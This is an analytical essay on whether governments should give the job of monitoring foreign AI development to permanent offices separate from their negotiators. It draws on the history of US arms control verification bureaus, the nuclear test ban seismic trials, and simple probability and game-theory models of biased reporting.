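# Permanent monitoring offices and negotiating teams in international AI governance

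## The two jobs and the ways to arrange them

International AI governance is the set of rules, promises and institutions through which states try to manage the development of artificial intelligence across borders. It involves two jobs, finding out what other countries and their companies are building and bargaining over what they may build. A government can give the first job to a standing monitoring body, which is a permanent office with its own staff, budget and mandate. Or it can leave that job to its negotiating team, the officials who bargain over the terms of an agreement on its behalf, and let them request information when they need it. States have faced the same choice over nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, and most of the vocabulary and nearly all of the experience come from those fields. Monitoring bodies for AI are new. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the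 British government, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI.

### A suspected training run

Two hypothetical governments are close to signing an agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it. It uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. One side's diplomats have assured the other's that their country has never exceeded the limit. Analysts on the other side then find a data centre that the first side never mentioned. Satellite pictures and shipping records suggest that it holds between 20,000 and 40,000 AI chips.

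A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Twenty thousand such chips would reach about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the limit, and forty thousand would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is over it. All these figures are illustrative. Because the estimate includes totals both under and over the limit, arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, and the diplomats hope to sign within weeks.

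The government's underlying worry is that its rival secretly has a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Compute is an imperfect guide to whether it does, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, would be a more direct check. But the rival would have to let an outsider run the test, and the testers would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the rival actually uses. Scher and Thiergart build their survey around three tasks that fit this case closely: locating the chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation is authentic. In 2024 they thought most of the methods still needed years of research,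 but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology.

### From data to response

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a briefing for the US Congress, divides treaty verification into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The case of the undeclared data centre would involve all five if the limit were already in force, but it involves only some of them before the treaty is signed.

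Monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of information about AI development, whether or not an agreement exists. Arms control specialists often use the word more narrowly. Ifft, a retired State Department official, defines it in *Witness for the Prosecution* as gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement. The wider sense is more useful here because the analysts found the data centre before anybody had an obligation. They relied on national technical means, which are a state's own methods of watching another from outside, such as satellites and seismic stations. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems without any treaty because they supply basic intelligence, whereas on-site inspections operate only within a treaty's framework. Collection produces raw data, such as images, shipping tallies and perhaps readings of electricity use.

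Analysts then sort this material for relevance and reliability, compare sources and combine them into an assessment with a stated uncertainty, in this case the range of 20,000 to 40,000 chips. More data may narrow the range. Woolf notes that it may also make things worse if the new material is unreliable or contradicts the old.

Verification is the use of monitoring to check whether a party is keeping a specific agreement. It usually requires less information than an intelligence service would want, but the information must be more exact. An intelligence service wants to know everything about a rival's model, while an official verifying a limit on training compute needs the FLOP count and a clear rule on which computations it includes. The agreement's wording largely determines what officials can check. Ifft explains that the nuclear test ban treaty forbids explosions but not preparations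 for them, so even clear signs of preparation do not justify a request for an inspection. Similarly, an AI agreement that limited training runs but not data centres would leave a rival free to build as many data centres as it liked.

Sources differ on where verification ends. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a UN disarmament institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, treats gathering information, analysing it and judging compliance as a single process. This obscures the compliance judgment, which is the step that matters most for the choice of institution. A compliance judgment is the formal decision on whether a party has broken a rule, as distinct from the evidence for it. Woolf calls this step essentially political rather than technical. The treaty text may be unclear, the data will almost certainly be incomplete, and political leaders have to decide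 whether an ambiguous activity is significant and how much risk it creates. Two honest governments could therefore reach different decisions from the same chip count.

The judgment also has more than two possible results. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" only for conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's legal obligations. Where the United States has reason to believe that a state may have fallen short, but the facts or the law remain uncertain, the department records a "compliance concern". For instance, the department found that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but it still recorded concern about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work. An estimate that straddles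 the limit looks like a clear case of a compliance concern. The department uses a different word, "adherence", for purely political commitments, which would include a voluntary pledge about AI.

Ifft also warns that saying a country has the "capability" to make biological weapons sounds like an accusation, although it is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. The risk of confusion is greater with AI, where the same word also describes what a model can do. Forty thousand chips give the rival the means to exceed the limit, but they don't prove that it did.

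The rival with the undeclared data centre may have misled the other side's diplomats, but there is no compliance to judge yet because nobody has signed an agreement. Woolf makes a similar point about the Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on December 31, 2012. The treaty set no requirement before that date, so neither side could comply with it or violate it until then.

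The last component, resolution, covers what a government does with its conclusion. Once a treaty is in force, the government can ask the other side for an explanation or a correction, through ordinary diplomatic channels or in a forum set up by the treaty. If that fails, it can change its own forces to offset the violation or, in extreme cases, leave the treaty. Before signature, the response is part of the negotiation. The team might demand an explanation of the data centre, insist on inspections, or decide that the agreement is worth having anyway.

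The negotiated text sets what the monitors look for next, and what they are able to see also shapes what negotiators propose. It is easier to confirm that a country has no missiles of a certain type than that it has only a few, and according to UNIDIR and VERTIC this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to ban the whole class. Monitors can also bring their experience into later negotiations. When the United States and Russia negotiated the New START treaty, signed in 2010, both delegations included people who had worked as inspectors under its predecessor.

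### Four arrangements

A government or treaty body has to decide where in this sequence one group hands the work to another. Existing institutions suggest four answers, though real examples don't fit these types neatly.

In the simplest arrangement, one office does both jobs. The US State Department came close in 2010, when it created a Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The bureau combined diplomacy with judging compliance, but the intelligence agencies still supplied the facts. Kimball (2025) recalls in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that Senator Richard Lugar opposed putting arms control and verification in a single bureau.

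Alternatively, two offices within one government can divide the work, as the State Department also did for a time. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved*, on the 2005 changes, an arms control bureau had general responsibility for negotiating new agreements, while a separate bureau handled verification and compliance. The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* made the head of the verification bureau the policy community's main representative to the intelligence agencies on verification and compliance. Treaty assessments are divided as well. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains that when a president sends a treaty to the Senate, a formal verification assessment signed by the secretary of state goes with it, and that the Senate will probably also have asked the intelligence community for its own assessment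 of how well the United States can monitor the treaty.

Under the third arrangement, an international technical body reports data and member states judge what it means. The test ban treaty is designed to work this way. Ifft describes a planned network of 337 facilities that feed seismic, sound and radioactivity data to a centre in Vienna. The centre passes the data to member states and helps those that lack their own analysts, but the states decide, individually or in the treaty's councils, what a tremor means. Similarly, inspectors under bilateral treaties may report an "ambiguity" but leave it to their governments to declare a "violation", partly to keep relations in the field calm and partly because a sound judgment may need information unavailable on site.

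The fourth arrangement, an international body that both reports and judges, is the hardest to illustrate. The nearest case is the UN Security Council, which set up its own inspectorates for Iraq and can impose sanctions or authorise force over what they find. But the Council's members are states, so governments still vote on what the inspectors report. Much the same is true of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board of Governors can find a country in non-compliance. There is no clear example of an international office whose own experts issue a binding verdict on a state's compliance with an arms treaty, so creating one for AI would be new.

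Proposals for AI institutions make a similar distinction. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, separates bodies that build scientific consensus from bodies in which states seek political agreement. Its model for the scientific bodies is the UN's climate science panel, whose motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Its model for the political bodies is the conferences of the parties to the climate convention. A scientific panel of this kind would be separate from the negotiators, but it would do only a small part of the monitoring job. It could summarise what researchers know about large training runs, but it would not search for undeclared data centres.

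### Permanent or separate

A government can make the monitors permanent without separating them from the negotiators, or separate them without making them permanent. Discussions of these arrangements tend to treat the two choices as one.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with questions of compliance under their 1972 strategic arms agreements through the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent forum of representatives who spoke for their governments. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that these treaties created no autonomous organisation to collect data or settle disputes. Each side did its own monitoring, reached its own conclusions and brought its complaints to the commission, where the representatives exchanged technical data and worked out compromises.

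The Iraq inspectorates were the reverse, separate but temporary. Their inspectors had no treaty to negotiate, and they existed for one mandate. Ifft observed in 2005 that the second inspectorate had proven capabilities but no current mission. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is both permanent and separate, with a technical secretariat of international civil servants. A few analysts on loan to a delegation for the length of the talks would be neither permanent nor separate.

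A permanent office does not guarantee permanent access, either. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate that New START expired in February 2026. The treaty's right to inspect ended with it, though the monitoring satellites stayed in orbit. An AI monitoring office that depended on inspections under an agreement could keep its staff and budget but lose most of what it could observe if the agreement expired.

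American practice since 1999 shows that the two features can change independently. Congress required a separate verification bureau, which opened that December. The 2010 reorganisation combined verification with arms control, and in July 2025 the State Department merged the resulting bureau with the one for nonproliferation. DiNanno welcomed the merger, saying the two bureaus had often been at odds. The law requires a compliance report every year, and the department published editions both in 2005, when the verification bureau was separate, and in April 2025, when it no longer was.

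## Whether to separate monitors from negotiators

A government can produce compliance reports without a separate monitoring office, but it may need one for people to believe them. Officials who want an agreement may interpret the evidence to suit it. On the other hand, the staff of a separate office may quarrel with the negotiators and care little whether the talks succeed.

### The case for separation

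Negotiators build their careers on the agreements they conclude. A negotiator who learns that the other side is cheating on an existing agreement has to admit that his own work is failing, and one who learns it during talks has a reason to wait until after the signing to raise it. These incentives can bias a negotiator's judgement without making him dishonest. In the case of the undeclared data centre, only the upper part of the estimate put a training run over the limit, and a diplomat who has spent two years on the text can honestly find the lower figure more plausible. *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004), an inspection report by the State Department's Office of Inspector General, gives this concern as part of the reason the United States created a separate verification bureau.

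Diplomats who aren't negotiating anything can have a similar motive, because they look after relations with the country under suspicion. In *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, Graham (2008) told the Senate that the regional bureau responsible for a country will often object to steps such as pressing Pakistan on nuclear proliferation or criticising Russia for apparent treaty violations, and that good short-term relations usually take priority. Graham had a side in this dispute, having spent much of his career at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the small independent agency that handled these questions from 1961 to 1999.

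At least one former official has alleged the problem that separation is meant to prevent. The unnamed official told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that Henry Kissinger put verification and negotiation under one person when he was secretary of state in the 1970s, and that officials then withheld intelligence on Soviet violations for long periods. The allegation is anonymous and was made some forty years after the events, so it is weak evidence on its own.

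A separate office can also keep its knowledge between rounds of talks. Negotiating teams disperse, and Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, warn that the present standstill in nuclear diplomacy may leave future negotiators less capable. The American verification bureau kept a database of records from all the country's arms control negotiations and the data associated with its treaties. Monitoring equipment also needs someone to defend its funding. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 2000–2001* (1999) mentions an aircraft that collects debris from nuclear tests and a radar that watches missile tests over the northern Pacific, which had both recently almost lost their funding. The committee proposed a fund of $5 million a year to rescue such equipment, to be managed by the head of verification.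 By 2004 Congress had created the fund but had put no money in it.

All this supports having a permanent monitoring staff more than it supports separating that staff from the negotiators. A permanent staff inside the negotiators' bureau could maintain the database just as well, though it might be worse at arguing to keep a radar that nobody needed for the current talks.

### The case against

Two offices that deal with the same treaty will compete over who speaks for the government, who sees the intelligence and whose memo reaches the minister, as the American offices did.

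Separation may also leave the people who write the rules without advice from the people who will apply them. Mayhew and colleagues hold that any successful verification system needs technical experts, who know what is feasible, as well as diplomats, who can negotiate it. In The Foreign Service Journal, Paula DeSutter, who headed the American verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, describes a dispute that arose from a gap in a treaty's wording. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles after the deadline for eliminating them. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its own SS-23s, and the United States discovered that Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them too. None of the three had signed the treaty. Whether the Soviet Union had broken it depended on who "possessed" the missiles, so American officials had to gather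 documents on when and how the Soviets had handed them over. In 1991 the United States accused the Soviet Union of having negotiated in bad faith, but this did not settle the question of possession.

An AI agreement could easily contain a similar gap. Suppose it limits the training runs that each party may conduct, and a company from one party rents chips in a third country. A diplomat might miss the problem in a draft, but an analyst who has tried to trace rented computing power would probably notice it.

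Monitors may insist on a standard that few agreements can meet, because people will blame them for missing a violation but hardly anybody will blame them for a treaty that never came into being. According to the Arms Control Association's 2005 analysis *The Bush Administration and Verification*, DeSutter's test was whether the United States could detect a violation early enough to reverse it, or at least to reduce the threat and deny the violator the benefits. The administration she served had rejected a set of inspection measures for the biological weapons treaty in 2001, a proposal she called "a feel-good agreement". In 2004 it stopped seeking formal international verification for a proposed ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. DeSutter defended both decisions. A few foreign officials suspected that verification was a pretext for avoiding the proposed ban, which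 they thought Washington did not want.

She may have been right about the inspections, since weak inspections can create false confidence. But outsiders could not easily tell a sound technical objection from a political one, which is a problem for any office with a reputation for hostility to agreements.

### What each bias does to a report

The harm from these two kinds of bias is different, and some arithmetic makes it clear. Suppose that the limit on training runs is now in force, and that before any monitoring the government puts the chance that its rival is violating it at 10%. Its monitoring office raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where there is a violation. Where there is none, it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance of a violation after an alarm:

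P(violation | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

In 2,000 such cases, the rival would be violating the limit in 200, and the office would catch 160 of those violations. It would also raise 90 false alarms in the other 1,800 cases, so 160 of its 250 alarms, or 64%, would be correct. Of its 1,750 clean reports, 40, or 2.3%, would miss a violation. Even a fairly good office is wrong in about a third of its alarms because most of the cases it examines are innocent.

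Now suppose that the negotiators control the office and withhold half its alarms, chosen at random. The office publishes 125 alarms, of which 80 are correct, so a published alarm still has a 64% chance of being correct. The other 125 cases are reported as clean, which brings the number of clean reports to 1,875. In 120 of those cases, or 6.4%, there was a violation.

Suppose instead that the monitors dislike the agreement and present weak signs as alarms. They catch no more real violations than before, but their false alarm rate rises to 20%, which means 360 false alarms. Only 160 of their 520 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

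| How the office reports | Chance of violation after an alarm | Chance of violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything it finds | 64% | 2.3% |
| Withholds half its alarms | 64% | 6.4% |
| Exaggerates, with 20% false alarms | 31% | 2.7% |

Withholding findings makes an office's clean reports less reassuring. A clean report from the honest office cuts the estimated chance of a violation by more than three quarters, from 10% to 2.3%, while the same report from the withholding office cuts it by only about a third. This hurts the negotiators themselves, who need convincing clean reports to defend the agreement at home. Exaggerating findings makes an office's alarms less credible. A government that would suspend the agreement if it thought a violation more likely than not should act on the honest office's alarm but not on the exaggerating office's.

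These figures assume that readers know about the bias and adjust for it. If they don't, they will take a clean report to mean a 2.3% risk when the true risk is 6.4%, or an alarm to mean a 64% risk when the true risk is 31%.

Real officials wouldn't withhold alarms at random. Withholding the weakest alarms would make the published ones more reliable, but withholding those most awkward for the talks, which may well be the best founded, would make the published ones less reliable. A high rate of false alarms can also result from a low threshold for raising an alarm rather than from bad faith, and lowering the threshold usually catches more violations. If the office detected 95% of violations with a 20% false alarm rate, only 35% of its alarms would be correct, but the chance of a violation after a clean report would be just 0.7%. A government that feared missed violations most might prefer that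 office, provided it knew these rates.

### When people believe a biased messenger

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that a neutral messenger is best. It studies mediation between states that may go to war, using a game-theoretic model of "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and matter only if the listener believes them.

In the model, one state is content with what it holds and has to decide how much to concede to an opponent that may be willing to fight for more. A mediator has imperfect information about whether the opponent is willing to fight, and she tells the first state what she thinks. If the first state believes her, it concedes more when she says the opponent will fight than when she says it won't, and larger concessions make war less likely. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore wants to say the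 opponent will fight, whatever she believes. The first state knows this, so it ignores her even when she is telling the truth.

Kydd illustrates the model with a state that holds 60% of the disputed territory or other prize, has a 40% chance of winning a war, and at first sees a 50% chance that the opponent is willing to fight. War would do the state damage equal to 30% of the prize's value. The mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose she concludes that the opponent probably won't fight. If she says so and the state believes her, it offers 10 of its 60 percentage points, and by her own estimate the risk of war is 20%. If she lies and says the opponent probably will fight, the state offers about 18 points, and the risk is about 3%.

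She will be honest only if she also cares how much the first state keeps. Kydd measures this with a weight, where 0 means she is neutral and 1 means she values the prize exactly as the first state does. For the same values, and if war harms her as much as it harms the state, she tells the truth only if her weight is between about 0.78 and 1.38. She wants peace too much to be honest if her weight is lower, and if it is higher, she is more hawkish than the state she is advising and would tell it to stand firm even against an opponent that will fight.

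Kydd's historical examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British, and the Argentines didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia, which leaned towards Serbia, warned the Serbian leader that NATO might really invade, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes his reading of the Kosovo case.

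Monitors help keep an agreement in force when they report that the rival is complying. By Kydd's reasoning, an office that wants the agreement above all else will report compliance whatever it finds, so sceptics in the legislature will discount its reports. They would take the same report more seriously from officials known to distrust the rival. This gives some support to staffing a verification office with hawks, provided they are not so hawkish that they would call any activity a violation.

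But a messenger can also be credible because she has nothing to gain. In Kydd's formulas, the minimum bias a mediator needs to be credible is proportional to her own loss if war breaks out, so it falls to zero if she would lose nothing. He compares this to asking the time of a stranger, who has no reason to mislead you. A neutral mediator is therefore hard to believe because she wants a settlement. A monitoring office whose budget and standing don't depend on an agreement's survival is more like the stranger. Its lack of a stake, which critics of separation count as a fault, makes it believable.

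Kydd's model of mediation fits monitoring imperfectly because monitors can often show their evidence, such as satellite photographs. It fits best where the sources are secret and the public has to take the office's word. The model also has only one round, whereas a permanent office reports year after year, so readers can compare its old reports with what later came out. Kydd points out that the closer a mediator is to one side, the less she may know about the other. This applies to monitoring too, since the people who know a rival's AI laboratories best may well be those who have spent years talking to its officials.

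### An independent agency, 1961–1999

The United States has tried several of these arrangements. In September 1961, President Kennedy signed the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. John McCloy, who presented the bill for the administration, argued in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". The agency's director had direct access to the president.

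The agency was separate from general diplomacy, but it both negotiated treaties and judged compliance with them, so it is not an example of monitors working apart from negotiators. Its independence from the State Department let it push for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s over the opposition of the department, which wanted a shared nuclear force with the NATO allies. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed otherwise. Independence gave the agency less protection against the White House. After a prominent senator attacked the 1972 strategic arms agreements, which the agency's director had negotiated, the Nixon administration cut the agency's budget by 30%.

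For its last 16 years the agency kept its verification staff in a separate bureau. Graham calls their independent view one of the agency's strengths, though he doesn't describe a case in which their view changed a finding.

The agency closed because of a political dispute that had little to do with verification. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge the independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department, and he could hold up approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention until he got his way. The agency's leaders decided to negotiate the best terms they could. Its work passed to the State Department on April 1, 1999.

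### The 1999 law

The State Department's plan for the merger split the verification staff between a special adviser to the under secretary for arms control and a deputy assistant secretary inside the arms control bureau. Neither position would require Senate confirmation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called this a demotion, arguing that the main advocate for verification would have far less standing than the officials responsible for reaching agreements, or for keeping up good relations with the countries that might break them. Former officials from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations, including two past directors of the abolished agency, wrote in support of the committee's position.

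Congress therefore required an Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance. The new bureau was fully operational by February 2000, according to the State Department's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance*. It prepared the annual compliance report and assessed whether the United States could verify each new agreement.

The department's reasons for objecting are harder to establish. In Graham's account, a separate bureau looked unattainable during the merger talks. Those talks ended with three other bureaus under the under secretary and a small verification office attached to him. The Washington Free Beacon reported in 2013 that the department had feared strict verification would complicate arms control, and had offered the small office as an alternative. Much of that report came from an unnamed former official who also claimed the department "never cares" about compliance,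 so it gives an opponent's version of the department's motives. The two accounts are compatible, and the department may also have disliked an extra bureau for ordinary organisational reasons.

The committee wrote that enforcing agreements would inevitably conflict with other bureaus' interest in good relations. It urged the department to send Congress the verification bureau's reports as written, with any objections from other bureaus in annexes. This is a simple remedy for withheld findings. An objecting bureau can still argue that a warning is mistaken, but it can't remove the warning from the report.

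The separation was only partial. Under the law, which OpenJurist's *22 USC 2652c* reproduces, the assistant secretary reported to the under secretary for arms control and international security, who also supervised the bureaus that negotiated. The assistant secretary had a seat in most government groups dealing with verification, including intelligence committees. The president could exclude the assistant secretary on national security grounds, and the heads of certain agencies could do so when the material was exceptionally sensitive, but they had to tell Congress in writing.

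### What the inspector general found

Between May and August 2004 the State Department's inspector general examined the arms control, nonproliferation and verification bureaus, which together employed more than 350 people. The inspectors concluded that the verification bureau had "developed the independence and autonomous voice that Congress sought", but that unclear lines of authority, an uneven workload and unproductive competition were holding back all three bureaus.

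No agreed text set out which bureau was responsible for what. Staff disputed the meaning of treaties, the intentions of Congress and the status of negotiations, and sent competing memos to the department's leaders. The department often brought conflicting views to meetings with other agencies, which reduced its influence. At a 2004 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and foreign delegations had to guess which to listen to.

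The verification bureau had also taken on too much. It took part in more than 30 intelligence groups, and it was building a rival analytical staff because it considered the support from the department's own intelligence bureau inadequate. Several of the verification bureau's employees told the inspectors that they had no training for the work. Its main product, the annual compliance report, was late. The most recent one covered both 2000 and 2001 and had reached Congress in June 2003.

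In December 2003, Libya promised to give up its chemical, nuclear and long-range missile programmes. The inspectors called the three bureaus' cooperation on this exemplary. But verification staff went to Libya to arrange the disarmament, and the same people were then due to report on whether Libya had kept its word and whether their own arrangements had been good enough. The inspectors pointed out that everyone would have found this unacceptable if the arms control bureau had done it. Monitors who help arrange disarmament can evidently acquire a negotiator's conflict of interest, even if they still work in the monitoring office.

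To keep an independent view, the inspectors proposed merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and replacing the verification bureau with a smaller, specialised office that reported directly to the secretary of state. The Senate would still confirm its head. They reasoned that an assistant secretary has the same rank as the officials he or she criticises, and so becomes one dissenting voice among many. An office above the bureaus, with no operations to run, would be easier to keep out of their disputes.

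### The mergers

The department took only part of this advice. In July 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced a merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, a hostile account of the changes, traces them to a draft of the inspector general's report. Some legislators briefly delayed the merger to ask for more information, according to Boese's *State Department Announces Reorganization*. But the verification bureau remained a bureau. Instead of shrinking, it took over some of the former arms control bureau's work, including the START treaty on strategic weapons, so its staff now had agreements of their own to look after.

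Three years later, a group of former officials took a harder line in *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* (Wulf, Rust and Ward, 2008). They recommended limiting the verification bureau to the legal minimum, to end the infighting and free its staff for other work. They also reported a serious loss of experienced civil servants. If the next administration could not quickly set up a new arms control bureau, they wanted it to move arms control into the verification bureau. The combined bureau of 2010 looked much like this fallback.

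The department combined the two roles most fully in 2012 and 2013, when Rose Gottemoeller was both its senior arms control negotiator and its head of verification. She was assistant secretary and acting under secretary at the same time for more than 19 months. Critics interviewed by the Washington Free Beacon said this violated the intent of the 1999 law. Yet the same article mentions two findings from that period that were unwelcome to Russia. A January 2013 report stated that the United States could not certify that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons stocks and facilities, and the June compliance report described Russian biological work that might have violated the biological weapons treaty. The June report came out months late, after pressure from House Republicans, but the separate bureau's reports had also been late.

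Later the words "verification and compliance" disappeared from the bureau's name. *Monniker Makeover for Arms Control Bureau*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, lists both negotiating agreements and verifying compliance among the tasks of the renamed Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged this bureau with the nonproliferation bureau. Kimball counted four earlier reshuffles since the late 1990s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the changes could make the department more effective in this field but asked where the money and staff would come from. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, objected that the merged bureau would have fewer leadership positions. DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, told the Senate in March 2026 that he aimed to "abolish fragmented efforts".

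The inspector general made much the same complaint in 2004. If DiNanno was right, the two reorganisations since then had not fixed the problem. By 2025 verification no longer had its own bureau, so a separate bureau can't explain the fragmentation he wanted to end. And in 2004 the inspectors found that the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus were fighting with each other as well as with the verification bureau. Rivalry seems to come from vague responsibilities, and a separate monitoring office is only one possible cause of those.

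### Judging separation from one country's history

Nobody can tell from this history whether separation makes compliance findings more accurate. DeSutter wrote in 2009 that the United States was the only government that published evaluations of other countries' compliance, so there is no second country to compare it with. Comparing periods within the United States doesn't help much, because the structure changed along with the president, the people in charge and the number of treaties under negotiation. Nobody has a full list of actual violations either, so the detection and false alarm rates of the separate and combined bureaus can't be calculated.

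The separate verification bureau faced little of the conflict that Congress feared, which arises only when negotiators have an agreement to protect. In 2004, inspectors described the arms control bureau as "largely in search of work". They found hardly any difference between the verification bureau's views and those of the under secretary, but warned that this might not last.

The history shows fairly well that monitors can be separate from negotiators without being independent of the government. In 2005 DeSutter's bureau said that no one supported effective verification more than the administration did. She conceded that the administration's own 2002 treaty with Russia was not effectively verifiable, but said this mattered little because relations had improved. That view was surprising from an office that was so strict about treaties the administration opposed. Hans Blix, who had led UN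 weapons inspectors in Iraq, saw a risk that national governments would blur such judgments to suit their own agendas.

Judging by the evidence from 2004, a government setting up an AI monitoring office would do better to separate particular tasks than whole bureaucracies. Technical staff could advise the negotiating team on what they would be able to check under a draft limit. Other officials, who take no part in the talks and run no programme of their own, would write the compliance assessment and send it, with any objections attached, directly to the head of government or the foreign minister. The inspector general proposed something close to this, but the department declined to try it, so there is no record of how well it works.

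Companies also matter much more in AI governance than they did in nuclear arms control, because those that build frontier models have their own interest in what the monitors report. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discuss proposals for an industry-funded American body that would test models before release. They compare companies paying for their own evaluation to firms paying credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, a field that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would separate writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools and running evaluations, and would bar industry money from the first. A monitoring office that was independent of the diplomats but funded by the companies it tested would still have a reason to withhold alarms.

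## Whether to start monitoring before an agreement exists

If a government opens a monitoring office before signing any agreement, its staff have no rules to verify. If it waits, its negotiators have to draft rules without knowing which ones can be checked. Monitors need a record of normal activity to tell a suspicious data centre from an ordinary one, and they need tested methods, both of which take years to produce. The detection and false alarm rates in the earlier calculations were assumptions. A real office can learn its own rates only by testing its methods on many sites whose activities it already knows.

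The ban on nuclear explosions is the longest test of an early start. Scientists began working out how to monitor a ban in 1958, and states adopted the treaty in 1996.

### The experts of 1958

In September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier under the Nevada desert, the first underground test to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how little anyone knew about detecting such a test from far away. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no seismic station more than 400 km away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska, though that recording contained many other signals of similar strength from the same day.

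A Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to study whether states could detect violations of a test ban. The delegates generally agreed that tests in the atmosphere and the oceans were easy to detect. The only detectable sign of a deep underground test would be seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. This system would correctly identify about 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have to investigate the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such unexplained events a year and the American side about 100.

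A few years of good recordings could have narrowed this gap, which mattered because each unexplained event might bring foreign inspectors onto a country's territory. Nobody built the posts, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

### A group that kept meeting

Experts kept meeting occasionally in Geneva. After a session in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted the same experts to work together continuously, with a mandate from politicians and a consistent agenda. In July 1976, the forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for arms control talks, created the Group of Scientific Experts.

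The group's job was to specify a monitoring system for a treaty that did not exist. Governments appointed its members and it reported to the diplomats' conference, but it neither negotiated a treaty nor judged anyone's conduct, so it was neither a negotiating team nor a monitor. The members designed a network of seismic stations, the links to carry the data and the centres to analyse it. They also divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording, or waveform, only on request.

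The group then ran three large international trials, using mostly natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Stations | Countries | Data centres | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 | 37 | 3 | Measurements only |
| April–June 1991 | 60 | 34 | 4 | Measurements and waveforms |
| From January 1995 (figures for early 1996) | 127 | 45 | 1 | Large volumes of digital data, collected in real time |

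The 1984 trial mainly exposed problems with communications. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), most measurements went out within a day, but slow telex lines in several countries could not handle the incoming traffic. Operators typed many messages by hand, and badly coded ones caused trouble at all three data centres. Some stations reported more than 20 events a day and others fewer than one. The group concluded that the final network would need digital stations and better links.

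By 1991, after 15 years, the group had made more progress on transmitting data than on interpreting them. In a trial that year, four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed the incoming data and compared their lists of events. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four lists (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). More than half the signals that stations reported matched no event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up large numbers of quarry blasts and rock bursts. Monitors need to know about this background before they can call an explosion suspicious. The trial had not dealt with how to identify the source of an event, although the scientists who summarised the results thought this crucial for states checking a test ban.

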